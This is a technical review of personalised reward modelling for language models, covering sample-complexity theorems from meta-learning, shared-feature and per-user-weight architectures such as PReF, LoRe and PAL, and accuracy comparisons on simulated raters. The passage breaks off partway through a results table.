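Repeated and three-way choices show that tastes differ. Learning the reward features that describe those differences is harder. The closest theory comes from meta-learning, which uses many small, related tasks to make new ones easier to learn, and here each rater is a task. A language model supplies $q$ raw numbers for each response (1,024 in the earlier example). Training has to find a map from these numbers to $d$ reward features, and each rater has a rule for choosing based on those features.

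In *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task*, Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues (2023) ask how few examples per task are enough to learn a map shared by all tasks. Each example is a list of $q$ numbers with a yes-or-no label. A linear map turns these numbers into $d$ features, and each task's rule compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. The theorem assumes that some map lets every task's rule label every example correctly, but makes no assumption about how the examples or tasks are distributed. In this setting, $d+2$ examples per task can be enough to learn the map, but $d+1$ are not enough, however many tasks there are.

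A rule with $d$ features and a threshold can fit almost any $d+1$ labelled examples perfectly, so the learner cannot tell which candidate map is better from $d+1$ examples per task. With $d+2$ examples per task, a bad map will sometimes leave a task that no rule can fit. The learner chooses the map with the fewest such failures across tasks.

A preference has no threshold, because swapping the two responses must reverse the choice. The same reasoning therefore lowers the minimum by one, to $d+1$ comparisons, or two for a single feature. Suppose the candidate feature is length, and a rater picks the longer response once and the shorter response once. No weight on length can explain both choices. If formality can explain both, the two choices together are evidence for formality over length, though neither would have been informative alone.

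The drawback is the number of raters. With the minimum number of examples, the guarantee requires

$$m = q\,d^2 \cdot O\!\left(\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d+2},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on a new task when its rule is as good as the learned map allows. For $q = 1{,}024$, an error of 0.1 and only two features, this is over a billion raters, even if the hidden constant is 1. For 32 features it is about $10^{52}$. The theorem is interesting because it shows what is possible in principle, but nobody could use it to plan a dataset.

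It also assumes that raters never choose inconsistently, whereas the ten people who repeated their judgements after three days gave the same answer only 68% of the time. Another result from Aliakbarpour and colleagues tolerates errors. With about $d\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ examples per task, the number of tasks needed grows only polynomially with $d$. For two features and an error of 0.1, that is about 460 comparisons per rater, again ignoring constant factors.

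Learning the map takes far less data per person than learning a person's own rule. Even with the right map, a new task needs about $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples, or 200 in this case. To predict well for every rater in the training data, the number of comparisons from each must be roughly

$$n \approx \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{q\,d}{m} + d\right).$$

The first term is each rater's share of the comparisons needed to learn the map. The second is the number needed to learn that rater's own weights, which adding other raters doesn't reduce. The two terms are equal when $m = q$, so with 1,024 raw numbers, going well beyond a thousand raters does little to reduce the number of comparisons each must give. If there are no more raters than features, sharing a map has no benefit.

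### How much easier it gets with favourable data

These guarantees have to cover the worst possible data. Thekumparampil, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Efficient Linear Meta-Learning by Alternating Minimization*, study a much easier case. The inputs follow a bell curve in every direction, the tasks between them use all $d$ features, and each answer is a real number with some noise, of standard deviation $s$, instead of a choice between two options. Their comparison of methods, converted to the symbols used here, treats $d$ as a small constant and ignores most logarithms:

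| Method | Error in the learned features | Examples needed per task |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting everything jointly, in theory | $s\sqrt{(m+q)/(mn)}$ | about $q + \ln m$ |
| Joint fitting by a practical algorithm | $s\sqrt{\max(m,q)/(mn)}$ | about $\ln m$ |
| Method of moments | $(1+s^2)\sqrt{q/(mn)}$ | a constant number |
| Alternating minimisation | $s\sqrt{q/(mn)}$ | about $(1+s^2)\ln m$ |
| Best any method can do | $s\sqrt{q/(mn)}$ | a constant number |

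Alternating minimisation fits each task's weights with the features fixed, then refits the features with the weights fixed, and repeats. Its error depends on the total number of examples, $mn$. Once each task has the required minimum, further examples therefore improve the shared features equally whether they come from old tasks or new ones.

The bounds for joint fitting are less encouraging. With $q = 1{,}024$, $s = 1$ and ten examples per task, increasing the number of tasks from 1,000 to 100,000 lowers the error bound for alternating minimisation from 0.32 to 0.03, but leaves the bound for practical joint fitting at about 0.32. This lack of improvement may come from the proof rather than the algorithm, since the actual error could be below the upper bound.

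The method of moments needs very few examples per task because it doesn't fit each task separately. A version of it also works for choices. Let $x$ be the difference between two responses' raw numbers, let $c$ be $+1$ if the rater picks the first response and $-1$ otherwise, and let the vector $v$ describe the rater's taste. If $x$ follows the same bell curve in every direction, the average of $c\,x$ points along $v$. With one comparison per rater, averaging $c\,x$ over the population gives only the average taste, which is zero if half the raters have taste $v$ and half have $-v$. With two comparisons per rater, the developer can instead average $c_1c_2\,x_1x_2^\top$, which gives a weighted average of $vv^\top$. Since $vv^\top$ is the same for $v$ and $-v$, opposite tastes don't cancel. The main directions of the resulting matrix are those in which raters' tastes lie.

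Two comparisons per rater, on different prompts, can therefore be enough to learn shared features, provided that there are many raters and the responses vary in every direction, which real responses often don't. *One for All (2022)* considers users who each prefer whichever item is closer to their own ideal point, under a distance measure that all users share. For some sets of items, every user is indifferent between every pair, so no number of comparisons is enough to learn the distance measure or the ideal points.

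For a new person with $\hat n$ examples, Thekumparampil and colleagues give a squared error that grows with

$$\frac{q\,d^2}{mn} + \frac{d}{\hat n}.$$

More training data can remove the first term, but only the new person can reduce the second.

### Guarantees for preference data

Park and colleagues give a guarantee for learning from comparisons. It limits how much reward a person loses when the system optimises an estimated reward instead of the true one. They make four main assumptions. First, each rater's true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ shared features. Second, the raters' weights are spread across all $d$ directions. Third, any two sets of features that explain everyone's rewards almost equally well must be nearly the same, apart from a rotation. Fourth, each rater has made enough comparisons for averages over that rater's data to be close to their expected values.

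Leaving out constants and a small regularisation term, the reward lost by a rater is at most about

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(N/\delta)}{mn} + \frac{d + \ln(m/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $C$ measures how well the compared responses cover the kind an ideal policy would write, $N$ is the covering number of the reward class, and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. The first term comes from learning the features and the second from learning the rater's weights. A new user who gives as many comparisons as each rater did gets almost the same guarantee.

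Because $N$ grows with the number of raters, more raters can't make the first term vanish. If the features are linear in the $q$ raw numbers, the term is proportional to

$$\frac{d^2}{n}\left(\frac{q}{m} + 1\right).$$

With $q = 1{,}024$, the bracket is 11 for 100 raters, 2 for 1,000 and 1.1 for 10,000. For a new user, the part that remains may only be a weakness of the proof, because the regression result above has no similar term. However, the limit from the person's own data is real, because Park and colleagues also prove that any method loses at least a constant times $C\sqrt{d/n}$ in the worst case. Halving this loss therefore takes four times as many comparisons from each person.

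The assumption about each rater's data is the hardest to accept. For linear features, it requires roughly $q$ comparisons per rater, which would be about a thousand here, while the median PRISM rater supplied about 50. The theoretical joint-fitting method in the table has a similar requirement, and Thekumparampil and colleagues object that with so many examples, each task could be learned separately. The guarantee thus covers raters who hardly need to share features. Sharing may still work with 50 comparisons per rater, but the guarantee doesn't cover that case.

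### Which tastes the raters have to cover

If no rater cares about humour, a model can't learn to measure it from their choices, however many comparisons they make. Park and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the raters' weights spread in every direction. Kang requires the weights to cover only the directions that could change which response is best.

In his setting, a fixed set of users keeps returning. At each step, a random user picks from a small set of responses, and the system refits the shared features and every user's weights. The candidate models form a closed and bounded family that includes the true model. For every user and prompt, the best response must beat the next best by at least a fixed margin.

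To define diversity, let $w_h$ be the weights of user $h$, and let $g$ be the difference between a wrong set of features and the true set for a given response. With the right weights but the wrong features, the mean squared error in users' scores is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g^\top G\,g\big], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}\big[w_h w_h^\top\big].$$

Diversity means that this quantity stays above some positive number for every model that has nearly the right weights but still recommends a worse response. This holds if $G$ has full rank, which it does when the users' weights span all $d$ directions. If everyone gives humour a weight of zero, $G$ is zero in that direction, and a mistake in the humour feature affects nobody's score.

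Kang proves that with diversity, the total reward lost by recommending the wrong response stays within a fixed limit, no matter how long the system runs. Without diversity, the worst-case loss grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. For a dataset collected in advance, the expected loss falls exponentially with the total number of choices. The theorems are stated in terms of total choices, so they don't give a minimum for each user.

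The claim that diversity is necessary is open to doubt. The theorem for data collected in advance doesn't assume diversity, and the other assumptions appear to imply it. Suppose two models have nearly the same weights and users' choices barely distinguish them. In a closed and bounded family of continuous models, their scores must then be nearly the same for every response. Since the best response scores higher than the others by a fixed margin, both models recommend it. If this argument is right, diversity holds whenever the other assumptions do, and the lower bound never applies.

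It also fits the humour example. If none of a fixed set of users cares about humour, a system that serves only them loses nothing by misjudging it. The misjudgement matters when a new user does care, and Kang's theorems don't cover new users. Diversity among raters is therefore most important for the inter-user generalisation that a public product needs.

Exponential improvement can also be slow. Suppose scores lie between −2 and 2, and the closest model that makes materially worse recommendations has a log-loss only 0.01 above the true model's. With the theorem's constants, the bound then shrinks by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) for every 28 million binary choices. The simulations needed less data than this, but still a lot. In one, ten users with ten reward features supplied 400,000 choices, or about 40,000 each. The reward lost levelled off before the halfway point, but the number of choices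 per person was already unrealistic by then. Each setting had only one run. The simulated population also met the diversity condition, so the simulation didn't test what happens when diversity fails.

### What it takes to learn a mild taste

A standard approximation for fitted models gives a usable number of comparisons, which none of these theorems does. If the shared features are already correct, estimating $d$ weights from $\hat n$ comparisons raises the expected log-loss by about $d/(2\hat n)$, compared with knowing the weights exactly. The approximation holds when $\hat n$ is much larger than $d$. With 200 comparisons, the increase is about 0.08 for 32 features and 0.02 for eight.

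The more tastes differ, the more estimation error a personal model can have and still beat the average one. In the divided population, knowing each user's preference lowers log-loss by 0.37, which leaves plenty of room for error. Real tastes can differ far less. In the Community Alignment data, for example, Movva and colleagues estimated personal slopes for the preference between paragraphs and bulleted lists. If two responses differ in format by a typical amount, using the average slope for everyone instead of each person's own raises log-loss by only about 0.02. A slope fitted to one person's choices alone becomes more accurate than the average slope after about 24 such comparisons. For the next most divisive feature, where personal slopes vary about half as much, it takes more than 80.

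A developer can combine the average slope with the user's own estimate. The best compromise starts from the average and moves towards the user's estimate by a fraction of about $\hat n/(\hat n + 24)$, which is a quarter of the way after eight comparisons. With this compromise, even a few choices help a little on average. But the 24 depends on how widely slopes vary across the population, and a developer can measure that only with raters who have each made more than one comparison.

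## How is a reward model fitted to a new user?

Adaptation starts with a trained network and perhaps ten or twenty choices by a user who was not in the training data. Most recent designs use those choices to fit only a short list of numbers, called the user weights. Barreto and colleagues describe the simplest version, the reward-feature model, and two other groups proposed nearly the same architecture at about the same time.

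### Shared features and personal weights

A reward model normally ends in a layer that outputs one score. Barreto and colleagues take a small open language model, Google DeepMind's Gemma 1.1 2B, and replace that layer with one that outputs $d$ reward features. A user's reward is the sum of these features, each multiplied by that user's weight for it.

Training learns the features and the raters' weights together. For comparison $j$ by rater $i$, let $g_{ij}$ be the features of the chosen response minus the features of the rejected one. Training minimises the log-loss

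$$-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ln\sigma\big(w_i\cdot g_{ij}\big)$$

over the network's parameters and the weights $w_1,\dots,w_m$. Every comparison adjusts the network, but it adjusts the weights of only the rater who made it.

Suppose half the raters like long answers and half like short ones. In a shared model, these preferences cancel out, and length has no effect on the score. A reward-feature model can give the first half a positive weight on length and the second half a negative one. Data from both halves then trains the network to measure length more accurately, because an accurate measure helps predict everyone's choices.

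Barreto and colleagues tested whether training needs labels showing which rater made each choice. They refitted only the last layer of the finished shared model to each new user, which did no better than leaving the model unchanged. They suggest that features learned from anonymous choices miss what people disagree about. That may be right, but the test also used ten comparisons to fit far more weights than the reward-feature model's 32, so the number of weights could explain some of the failure.

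### Four choices by one user

For a new user, the developer freezes the network and fits only the weights. Suppose the two features are length and formality, and the average rater has weights of 1 and 0.5, so the generic reward favours long and fairly formal answers. A new user starts with those weights. The developer then picks the weights $w$ that minimise

$$-\sum_{j}\ln\sigma(w\cdot g_j) + \tfrac12\lVert w-\bar w\rVert^2,$$

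where $\bar w$ is the average rater's weights. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the average. At the minimum,

$$w = \bar w + \sum_j p_j\,g_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the fitted model gives to the response the user rejected. A choice that the model already predicts well has a small $p_j$ and barely moves the weights, while a surprising one moves them a lot.

In the table, the user makes four choices, and the developer refits the model after each one. The last column gives the predicted chance that this user prefers a response two units longer than the alternative and equally formal.

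| The user picks the response that is | Difference in length, formality | Weight on length | Weight on formality | Chance of preferring the long one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no choices yet) | | 1.00 | 0.50 | 88% |
| much shorter, equally formal | −2, 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 50% |
| shorter, more formal | −1, 1 | −0.14 | 0.78 | 43% |
| much shorter, less formal | −2, −1 | −0.51 | 0.43 | 26% |
| longer, much more formal | 1, 2 | −0.46 | 0.77 | 28% |

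For the first choice, the model gives each of the two responses a probability of one half, so the weights move by half of (−2, 0). The third choice lowers the weight on formality because the user gave up some formality to get a shorter answer, and the fourth raises it again. After four choices, the model predicts that the user dislikes length, which the average rater likes, but how strongly is still very uncertain.

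Weights of −1.5 and 1 predict all four choices correctly, so doubling them makes every prediction more confident and lowers the log-loss. Without a penalty, the weights would grow without limit, and the model would predict the user's choices with near certainty after only four answers. This happens whenever some set of weights correctly predicts all of a user's choices, which is common when the user has made only a few.

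### An easy fit after a hard one

With the features frozen, fitting the weights is a convex problem, meaning the loss is a bowl-shaped function of the weights. This is because the gap between two scores is linear in the weights, the log-loss is a convex function of that gap, and a sum of convex functions is convex. Descent methods such as gradient descent therefore reach the lowest loss from any starting point. If no comparison varies a particular feature, the log-loss doesn't depend on that feature's weight, and the penalty keeps the weight at its average.

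The training loss is not convex, because training multiplies two unknowns. For one rater and one feature, these are the feature difference $f$ and the weight $w$. Setting both to 1 gives the same prediction as setting both to −1, but halfway between these settings both are zero and the model predicts 50–50. If the two settings fit the rater's choices better than a 50–50 prediction does, the loss is higher at the midpoint than at either setting, which is impossible for a convex loss.

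Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that training from different random starts gave models of quite different quality. Their method, PReF, deals with this in two steps. It first arranges the training data in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each pair of responses, and applies singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a table by the product of two thinner ones. For example, if choices count as +1 and −1, and half the raters always choose the longer response while the rest always choose the shorter one, then one number per rater and one per pair reproduce the whole table. PReF then uses the numbers from the decomposition as the starting point for training on the usual log-loss, with a penalty on large rater weights.

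The penalty is included because the data don't determine the scale of the features and weights. Doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves all predictions unchanged. More generally, the developer can replace the features with any reversible mixture of them and adjust the weights to keep the same predictions. Over ten training runs, leaving out either the starting point or the penalty made the results vary more.

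Because of the same freedom, a model whose features each mix length and formality equally can be as good as one with a separate feature for each. This limits how far a single feature can be interpreted as a criterion that people use, as Barreto and colleagues suggest doing. Shenfeld and colleagues instead look at the main directions along which the feature scores vary. They gave GPT-4 the highest- and lowest-scoring responses for each direction, and it produced labels such as informal versus formal, close to the traits they had built into their simulated users.

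Singular value decomposition works only if several people judged the same pairs. PRISM has no such overlap, so Shenfeld and colleagues had language models simulate users, adding enough judgements to reach 50 per prompt. They call the learning problem ill-posed without overlap, which is true for a plain table, where nothing would connect one rater's row with another's. But here a network computes the features from the text, so length still links two raters who judged different long answers. Bose and colleagues train on PRISM's original choices, which lack this overlap, so it seems to be a requirement of PReF's starting point rather than of learning features in general. Community Alignment offers some overlap from real people.

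### How many features?

A model with too few features cannot represent some users' tastes, however many choices those users make. If its only feature mixes length with formality, for example, it cannot represent someone who wants short, formal answers. Barreto and colleagues simulated users who each independently like or dislike 13 properties of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs. A model needs at least 13 features to represent every combination of these tastes. In their tests, a model with 32 or more features predicted new users' preferences about equally well whether their tastes were similar or very different.

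Too many features cause problems in both training and adaptation. If there are as many features as raters, training could make each feature one rater's reward, giving that rater a weight of 1 on it and 0 on the rest. This would fit the training data, but the raters would have no features in common, and a new user's reward would be a mixture of individual raters' rewards. In adaptation, each added feature is another weight to estimate from the new user's few choices.

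The right number of features depends on how many choices each new user will make. Shenfeld and colleagues gave their model 40 choices from each new user on the augmented PRISM data and found little gain beyond six features. The singular values of the training table, which measure how much each further feature would explain, levelled off at about the same point. Barreto and colleagues got good predictions from 32 features with only 30 comparisons per user, but their simulated users applied the 13 criteria without error. Real people contradict themselves, so fitting 32 weights to a real user would probably take more than 30 comparisons.

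A developer can choose the number of features by setting some raters aside entirely, fitting the model to each of them with a realistic number of choices, and testing its predictions on the rest of their choices. Holding out only some comparisons from each training rater would favour too many features, because those raters' weights are fitted to far more data than a new user will provide.

### Choosing what to ask

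When users are willing to answer questions, the developer can choose which ones to ask. After the first choice in the example, the model has learned something about the user's preferences about length but nothing about formality, so a pair that differs in formality would be more informative than another that differs only in length.

PReF makes this precise with a matrix that records how much past choices have revealed in each direction:

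$$H = \sum_j \sigma'(w\cdot g_j)\,g_j g_j^\top + \beta I.$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty on the weights. The factor $\sigma'$, the slope of the sigmoid, is largest when the model gives both options equal probability, so a choice adds almost nothing to $H$ when the model gives one option a probability near 1. In the example, with $\beta = 1$, the first choice raises the entry of $H$ for length from 1 to 2 and leaves the entry for formality at 1. The uncertainty about a candidate question with feature difference $g$ is proportional to $\sqrt{g^\top H^{-1} g}$. Among differences of equal size, this uncertainty is largest for one that varies only formality.

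PReF computes the direction in which its estimate of the user's preferences is most uncertain and steers a language model to write two responses that differ along it. In a simulation, 15 comparisons chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

Shenfeld and colleagues support the rule with a proof that the true weights lie, with high probability, within a region around the estimate. The bound is loose because the region's size includes a factor that grows exponentially with the number of features. This factor is about 400 with six features, but it is the same for every candidate question, so it doesn't affect which one the method picks. A more serious limit is that the method's questions cover only directions that the learned features represent.

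PReF's penalty also pulls weights towards zero rather than towards the average rater. Before the user's first answer, the model therefore gives every response the same score, which is a worse starting point than the shared reward. Pulling the weights towards the average, as in the table above, would avoid this without requiring anything extra.

### Blends and ideal points

LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues, keeps the same architecture but models each user's reward as a blend of base rewards, using the non-negative weights described earlier. The set of such weights is convex, so adapting to a new user stays easy. In their experiments, Bose and colleagues freeze the network's earlier layers and train only a linear map from its 4,096 internal numbers to the base rewards. They also describe versions that retrain more of the network.

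LoRe averages the loss over each rater's comparisons before summing across raters, so someone who judged 1,000 pairs counts no more than someone who judged 50. In a dataset like HH-RLHF, where 28 raters supplied most of the choices, this would keep those 28 from determining which base rewards the model learns. But it also gives a rater with three noisy choices as much weight as one with 300.

The restriction replaces the penalty, since weights that add up to one can't grow without limit. It also caps the gap between a user's scores for two answers at the largest gap any base reward gives them. If one base reward scores a long answer 3 points above a short one, and another scores it 3 points below, a user's gap can lie anywhere between −3 and 3. A user who doesn't care about length gets a weight of one half on each.

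But when there are very few choices, the restriction can cause the fitting to assign the user wholly to one type. With a single comparison, the loss is lowest when the gap in favour of the chosen response is as large as possible, so the best blend puts all its weight on the base reward that favours that response most. The developer can prevent this by stopping the fitting early or adding a penalty.

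*PAL* also blends a few prototypes, but in one of its two versions each user has an ideal point, and the reward falls with a response's distance from it. This suits tastes with a happy medium. A user with a plain weight on length always wants more or always wants less, while an ideal point can sit at 100 words. The difference from a reward-feature model is smaller than it looks. If $f$ is a response's position and $a$ the user's ideal point,

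$$-\lVert f-a\rVert^2 = -\lVert f\rVert^2 + 2\,a\cdot f - \lVert a\rVert^2.$$

The last term is the same for both responses, so it cancels in any comparison. The remaining terms are a set of features with personal weights and one extra feature, $-\lVert f\rVert^2$, that has the same weight for everyone. A reward-feature model could represent the same taste by learning to output length and its square.

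Adaptation is not always convex in this version, because PAL passes the blended ideal point through the same network as the responses. If that network is nonlinear, the gap is no longer linear in the weights. The other version of PAL avoids the problem by blending prototype directions that depend on the prompt and taking the inner product of the blend with the response. Bose and colleagues point out that this second version is a special case of LoRe.

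PAL comes with its own analysis of how many comparisons each person must give. It assumes a linear network and random responses spread evenly over a sphere. Write $q$ for the raw numbers per response and $d$ for the number of prototypes. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the excess loss on new choices by the raters is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{q^2+dq+dm}{mn}}.$$

With enough raters, the bound approaches $\sqrt{d/n}$, so each rater needs a number of comparisons proportional to $d$. An earlier result without prototypes required a number proportional to $q$. With $q = 1{,}024$ raw numbers and $d = 5$ prototypes, the reduction is large, but it requires more than about 210,000 raters.

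For someone outside the training data who gives $\hat n$ comparisons (the theorem takes $\hat n$ equal to $n$), the corresponding bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q^2+qd^2}{m}} + \sqrt{\frac{d}{\hat n}}.$$

More comparisons per rater don't reduce the first term. Reducing it to 0.1 with the same numbers would take about 107 million raters, so the bound is useful for identifying which quantities matter, but not for deciding how many people to recruit. In an experiment on summaries, 20 comparisons from each new user were enough to predict new users' preferences about as well as the raters' preferences. The task was easy, however, because there were only two groups of people, one preferring longer summaries and the other shorter ones, and the model had two prototypes.

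For a user who has made no choices yet, the reward model can start from the average of the raters' blends of prototypes. *PAL* compares this to the recommendations that Netflix shows a new account. For users outside the range of the existing prototypes, it suggests that the system keep learning new prototypes.

### Keeping track of uncertainty

All of these methods end with a single set of weights for each user, whether the user has made one choice or a hundred. After the first choice, the user in the example has a weight of 0 for length and 0.5 for formality. If two new responses are equally long but one is three units more formal, their rewards differ by 1.5, and the model gives an 82% probability that the user will prefer the more formal one. But the user's first choice gave no information about formality, and the 0.5 is still the average rater's weight.

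The penalty in the example is equivalent to assuming that users' weights vary around the average with a variance of 1. The gap then has a variance $s^2$ of 9. A standard approximation divides the gap by $\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}$ before converting it to a probability, which lowers the prediction from 82% to 67%. The model still ranks the formal response first, because dividing by a positive number can't change the sign of the gap. Accounting for uncertainty therefore makes predictions less overconfident, but can't by itself change which of two responses the model ranks first. The uncertainty could help a system decide when to ask a question.

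*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) builds uncertainty into training as well. A network turns each of the user's comparisons into a bell curve over a space of possible tastes. The less a comparison reveals, the wider its curve. Multiplying these curves gives one curve for the user, which gets narrower with every comparison. Comparisons with narrow curves count for more. Each reward feature has its own bell curve in the same space, and the user's weight on a feature is larger when that feature's curve is closer to the user's. The weights are positive and add up to one, as in LoRe.

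During training, the method shrinks the gap with the same approximation as above. The variance in this approximation measures how much the features differ on the pair, with each feature weighted by the user's weight for it. When the weights are spread out and the features differ, the comparison has less influence on training.

This handles scarce data less directly than the name suggests. If all the features' curves have the same width, the width of the user's curve adds the same amount to every distance and doesn't affect the weights. A user with one choice could then get weights as concentrated as those of a user with fifty, and the model would treat both as equally certain. The user's curve also doesn't widen when choices conflict, because the network sets each comparison's width from that comparison alone. Conflicting choices can spread out the weights only by leaving the centre of the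 user's curve between several features.

In the reported results, the method still does better than its competitors when choices are few. On PRISM, its lead over the best competitor was largest, at 1.9 percentage points, when each new user gave a single comparison. Replacing the adjusted loss with the ordinary one lowered overall accuracy by 3.6 points. The method's probabilities were also much closer to the observed frequencies than a shared model's, with an average error of 0.027 instead of 0.084. But the comparison with a shared model does not separate the effect of tracking uncertainty from that of personalisation. A reward-feature model with a penalty and the simple correction above would be a fairer baseline.

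### Reading choices instead of fitting weights

For a new user, the variational method's network reads the user's comparisons and produces the weights in one pass, without fitting. This idea is older than the reward-feature model. It appears in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), where an encoder summarises the user's comparisons as a vector. The reward model takes this vector as an extra input instead of using user weights. The vector is slightly random during training, so the reward model has to give sensible rewards for a region of vectors, including some that no rater produced.

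Group preference optimisation (2023) applies a similar idea to groups of people. A small transformer, the type of network behind language models, takes examples of one group's preferences as input and predicts that group's other preferences.

Both methods learn a procedure for inferring tastes. To train it, the developer hides some of each rater's choices and has the network predict them from the rest. This lets a person's past choices influence the reward in ways that a weighted sum cannot express. However, the encoder's output may not explain the choices it has just received, whereas fitting weights always lowers the loss on those choices. Bose and colleagues found that variational preference learning improved little as new users supplied more comparisons, because its vectors barely changed. Shenfeld and colleagues found that its results leveled off after ten comparisons. With very little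 data per rater, the encoder may also learn to give everyone nearly the same vector, so that the system acts almost like a shared model.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, analyse what such a network can learn. They assume that the reward features are known, that each type of person has a fixed set of weights, and that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Their network is a transformer with a single, simplified layer. Write $x_j$ for the feature difference in the user's comparison $j$, and $c_j$ for the choice, coded as +1 or −1. For a new pair with difference $x$, the network predicts the gap

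$$\Big(\frac{1}{\hat n}\sum_{j} c_j x_j\Big)^{\!\top} U\,x,$$

where training has fixed the matrix $U$. Reading the choices therefore means averaging them, as the method of moments does.

The average of a user's past choices understates strong tastes. Suppose a user has weights of 4 and 1, and each past pair differed by one unit in one feature. The user's average choice is then 0.96 for the first feature and 0.46 for the second, so a taste four times as strong looks only about twice as strong. Suppose a new response is one unit better than the alternative on the first feature and three units worse on the second. The user favours the new response, because the true gap is 4 − 3 = 1. A matrix that treats both features alike gives a gap proportional to 0.96 − 1.39, which is negative, so it favours the alternative. Another matrix might be right for this user, but no single matrix is right for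 users with every strength of preference. Sun and colleagues prove that for some populations the network's predictions stay wrong even with unlimited data.

The proof shows that this network can't do this kind of adaptation from choices alone, which is narrower than their conclusion that no method can. In their setting, the features are known and vary in every direction, so different weights always produce different average choices, and enough choices determine the weights exactly. Logistic regression finds them by searching for the weights whose predicted average matches the observed one. A transformer with more layers could in principle learn to do a similar search.

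The proposed remedy is to record how long people take to choose. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, evidence for each option builds up noisily until it reaches a threshold, so people choose faster when they have a strong preference. Under this model, the average choice divided by the average response time is exactly twice the gap. For a gap of 4 this is 0.96/0.12 = 8, and for a gap of 1 it is 0.46/0.23 = 2, which preserves the 4-to-1 ratio between the gaps. A fixed matrix can then recover any user's weights.

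The guarantee covers weights that never occurred in training. If $K$ people of the same type answer each question, the expected squared error is at most a constant times

$$\frac1{\hat n}+\frac1n+\frac1K+\frac1{\sqrt{nK}}.$$

The number of raters $m$ does not appear in the bound because the analysis assumes training on the whole population rather than a sample. The $1/K$ term makes personalisation difficult. One person's response time on a single question is very noisy, and the term vanishes only with many people who share exactly the same weights. For a single user, $K$ is 1, so more comparisons never bring the bound to zero. The user could answer each question many times, but memory would make the later answers faster and less independent.

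The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. Sun and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on simulated choices. It predicted 92.5% of choices by people like those in training but only 69.4% by people with unfamiliar tastes. Adding response times raised accuracy for unfamiliar tastes to 87.5% and lowered it for familiar ones to 90.5%. They also used data from 42 real people choosing between pairs of snacks. There, response times raised accuracy for unfamiliar people from 63.1% to 70.5% when the model was given 16 past choices, and from 58.1% to 60.5% when it was given four.

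The snack data suit the method because people can take in the options quickly and the features come from each person's ratings of the food. Someone comparing a 356-word answer with a 53-word one spends most of the time reading. A developer would have to separate reading time from deciding time, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to measure reliably.

### Data, computation and unfamiliar tastes

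| | Fitting weights | Reading past choices |
|---|---|---|
| What training must learn | the features, and weights for each rater | how to infer a taste from a few choices, and how to score responses given that taste |
| Work for each new user | a small optimisation | one pass through a small network |
| Effect of further choices | weights approach the best available for these features | depends on training; gains may stop early |
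| Users unlike the raters | any mix of the learned features, if the weights are unrestricted | no assurance without assumptions like those of Sun and colleagues |

Both routes need rater labels and several choices per rater. A network that takes choices as input depends even more on having varied raters, because each rater provides only one example of how a set of choices relates to a taste. PRISM provides 1,500 such examples, regardless of how many comparisons each rater made. Training on smaller subsets of each rater's choices gives the network more inputs to learn from but adds no new tastes.

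Inferring a user's weights is faster than fitting them, but the difference is small for each person. In the variational paper's measurements, inference took 0.6 milliseconds, while the fitting methods took 83 to 114. For a million users, that is about ten minutes versus roughly a day or more. These figures exclude the language model's pass over the user's comparisons, which both approaches require. Some of the gap probably comes from how the researchers ran the fit, because a suitable algorithm can fit a logistic regression with a few dozen weights in a handful of steps. Barreto and colleagues mention a practical advantage of fitting, which is that a central server can train the features while each user's weights can be fitted locally with modest resources.

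How well a reward model can fit a user with unfamiliar tastes depends mainly on whether the user weighs the same qualities differently from the raters or cares about a quality that none of them cared about. Suppose every rater likes long answers, some more than others. A reward-feature model with unrestricted weights can still fit someone who dislikes them by making one weight negative. LoRe and PAL can't unless a prototype favours short answers, and an encoder may never have learned to represent such a person's choices. But none of these methods can recover a user's taste for humour if no rater cared about it.

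A developer could also combine the two methods by using a network to estimate the weights from the user's first few choices, then fitting them with a penalty that pulls towards that estimate instead of the average rater. The estimate would matter most at the start and less as choices accumulate. Before using the fitted weights, the developer can check that they predict a few held-out choices better than the generic weights do, although with only five held-out choices this check will often be wrong.

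## When does a user-specific reward model predict choices better than a shared one?

Researchers compare the two kinds of model on pairs of responses that a person has judged but neither model has seen. Accuracy is the share of these pairs where the model scores the person's preferred response higher, so guessing gives 50%. The user-specific model also gets a few of the person's other choices beforehand. Barreto and colleagues ran the most controlled test of this kind, using simulated people whose tastes they knew exactly.

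### Simulated people with known tastes

The pairs come from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with answers written by language models. Each response has 13 measured properties. Some need only a count, such as length or the proportion of vowels. Others depend on grammar, such as the proportion of adverbs, or on meaning, such as the proportion of words that are synonyms of a word in the prompt. Each simulated person likes or dislikes every property, so there are 8,192 possible people. For each response in a pair, the simulated person adds up the properties they like and subtracts the ones they dislike, then always picks the response with the higher total.

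The probability $p$ that a person likes any given property controls how much these people agree. At $p = 0.5$ they are as divided as possible, and when $p$ is near 1 almost everyone likes almost every property.

The shared model and the reward-feature model both started from Gemma 1.1 2B and trained on about 60,000 pairs. The usual setting had 60 raters, a $p$ of 0.7, 32 reward features and 30 choices from each new user. The reward-feature model had no access to the 13 properties, so it had to learn features from the raters' choices. Each pair appeared about three times in training, each time with a randomly chosen rater. That gave roughly 3,200 judgements per rater, compared with about 50 from the median PRISM rater. The researchers then tested both models on 500 new people, with about 100 test pairs each, and repeated the procedure five times.

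### Five choices are too few

| Choices from each new user | Accuracy of the reward-feature model | 99% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 57.5% | 1.1 |
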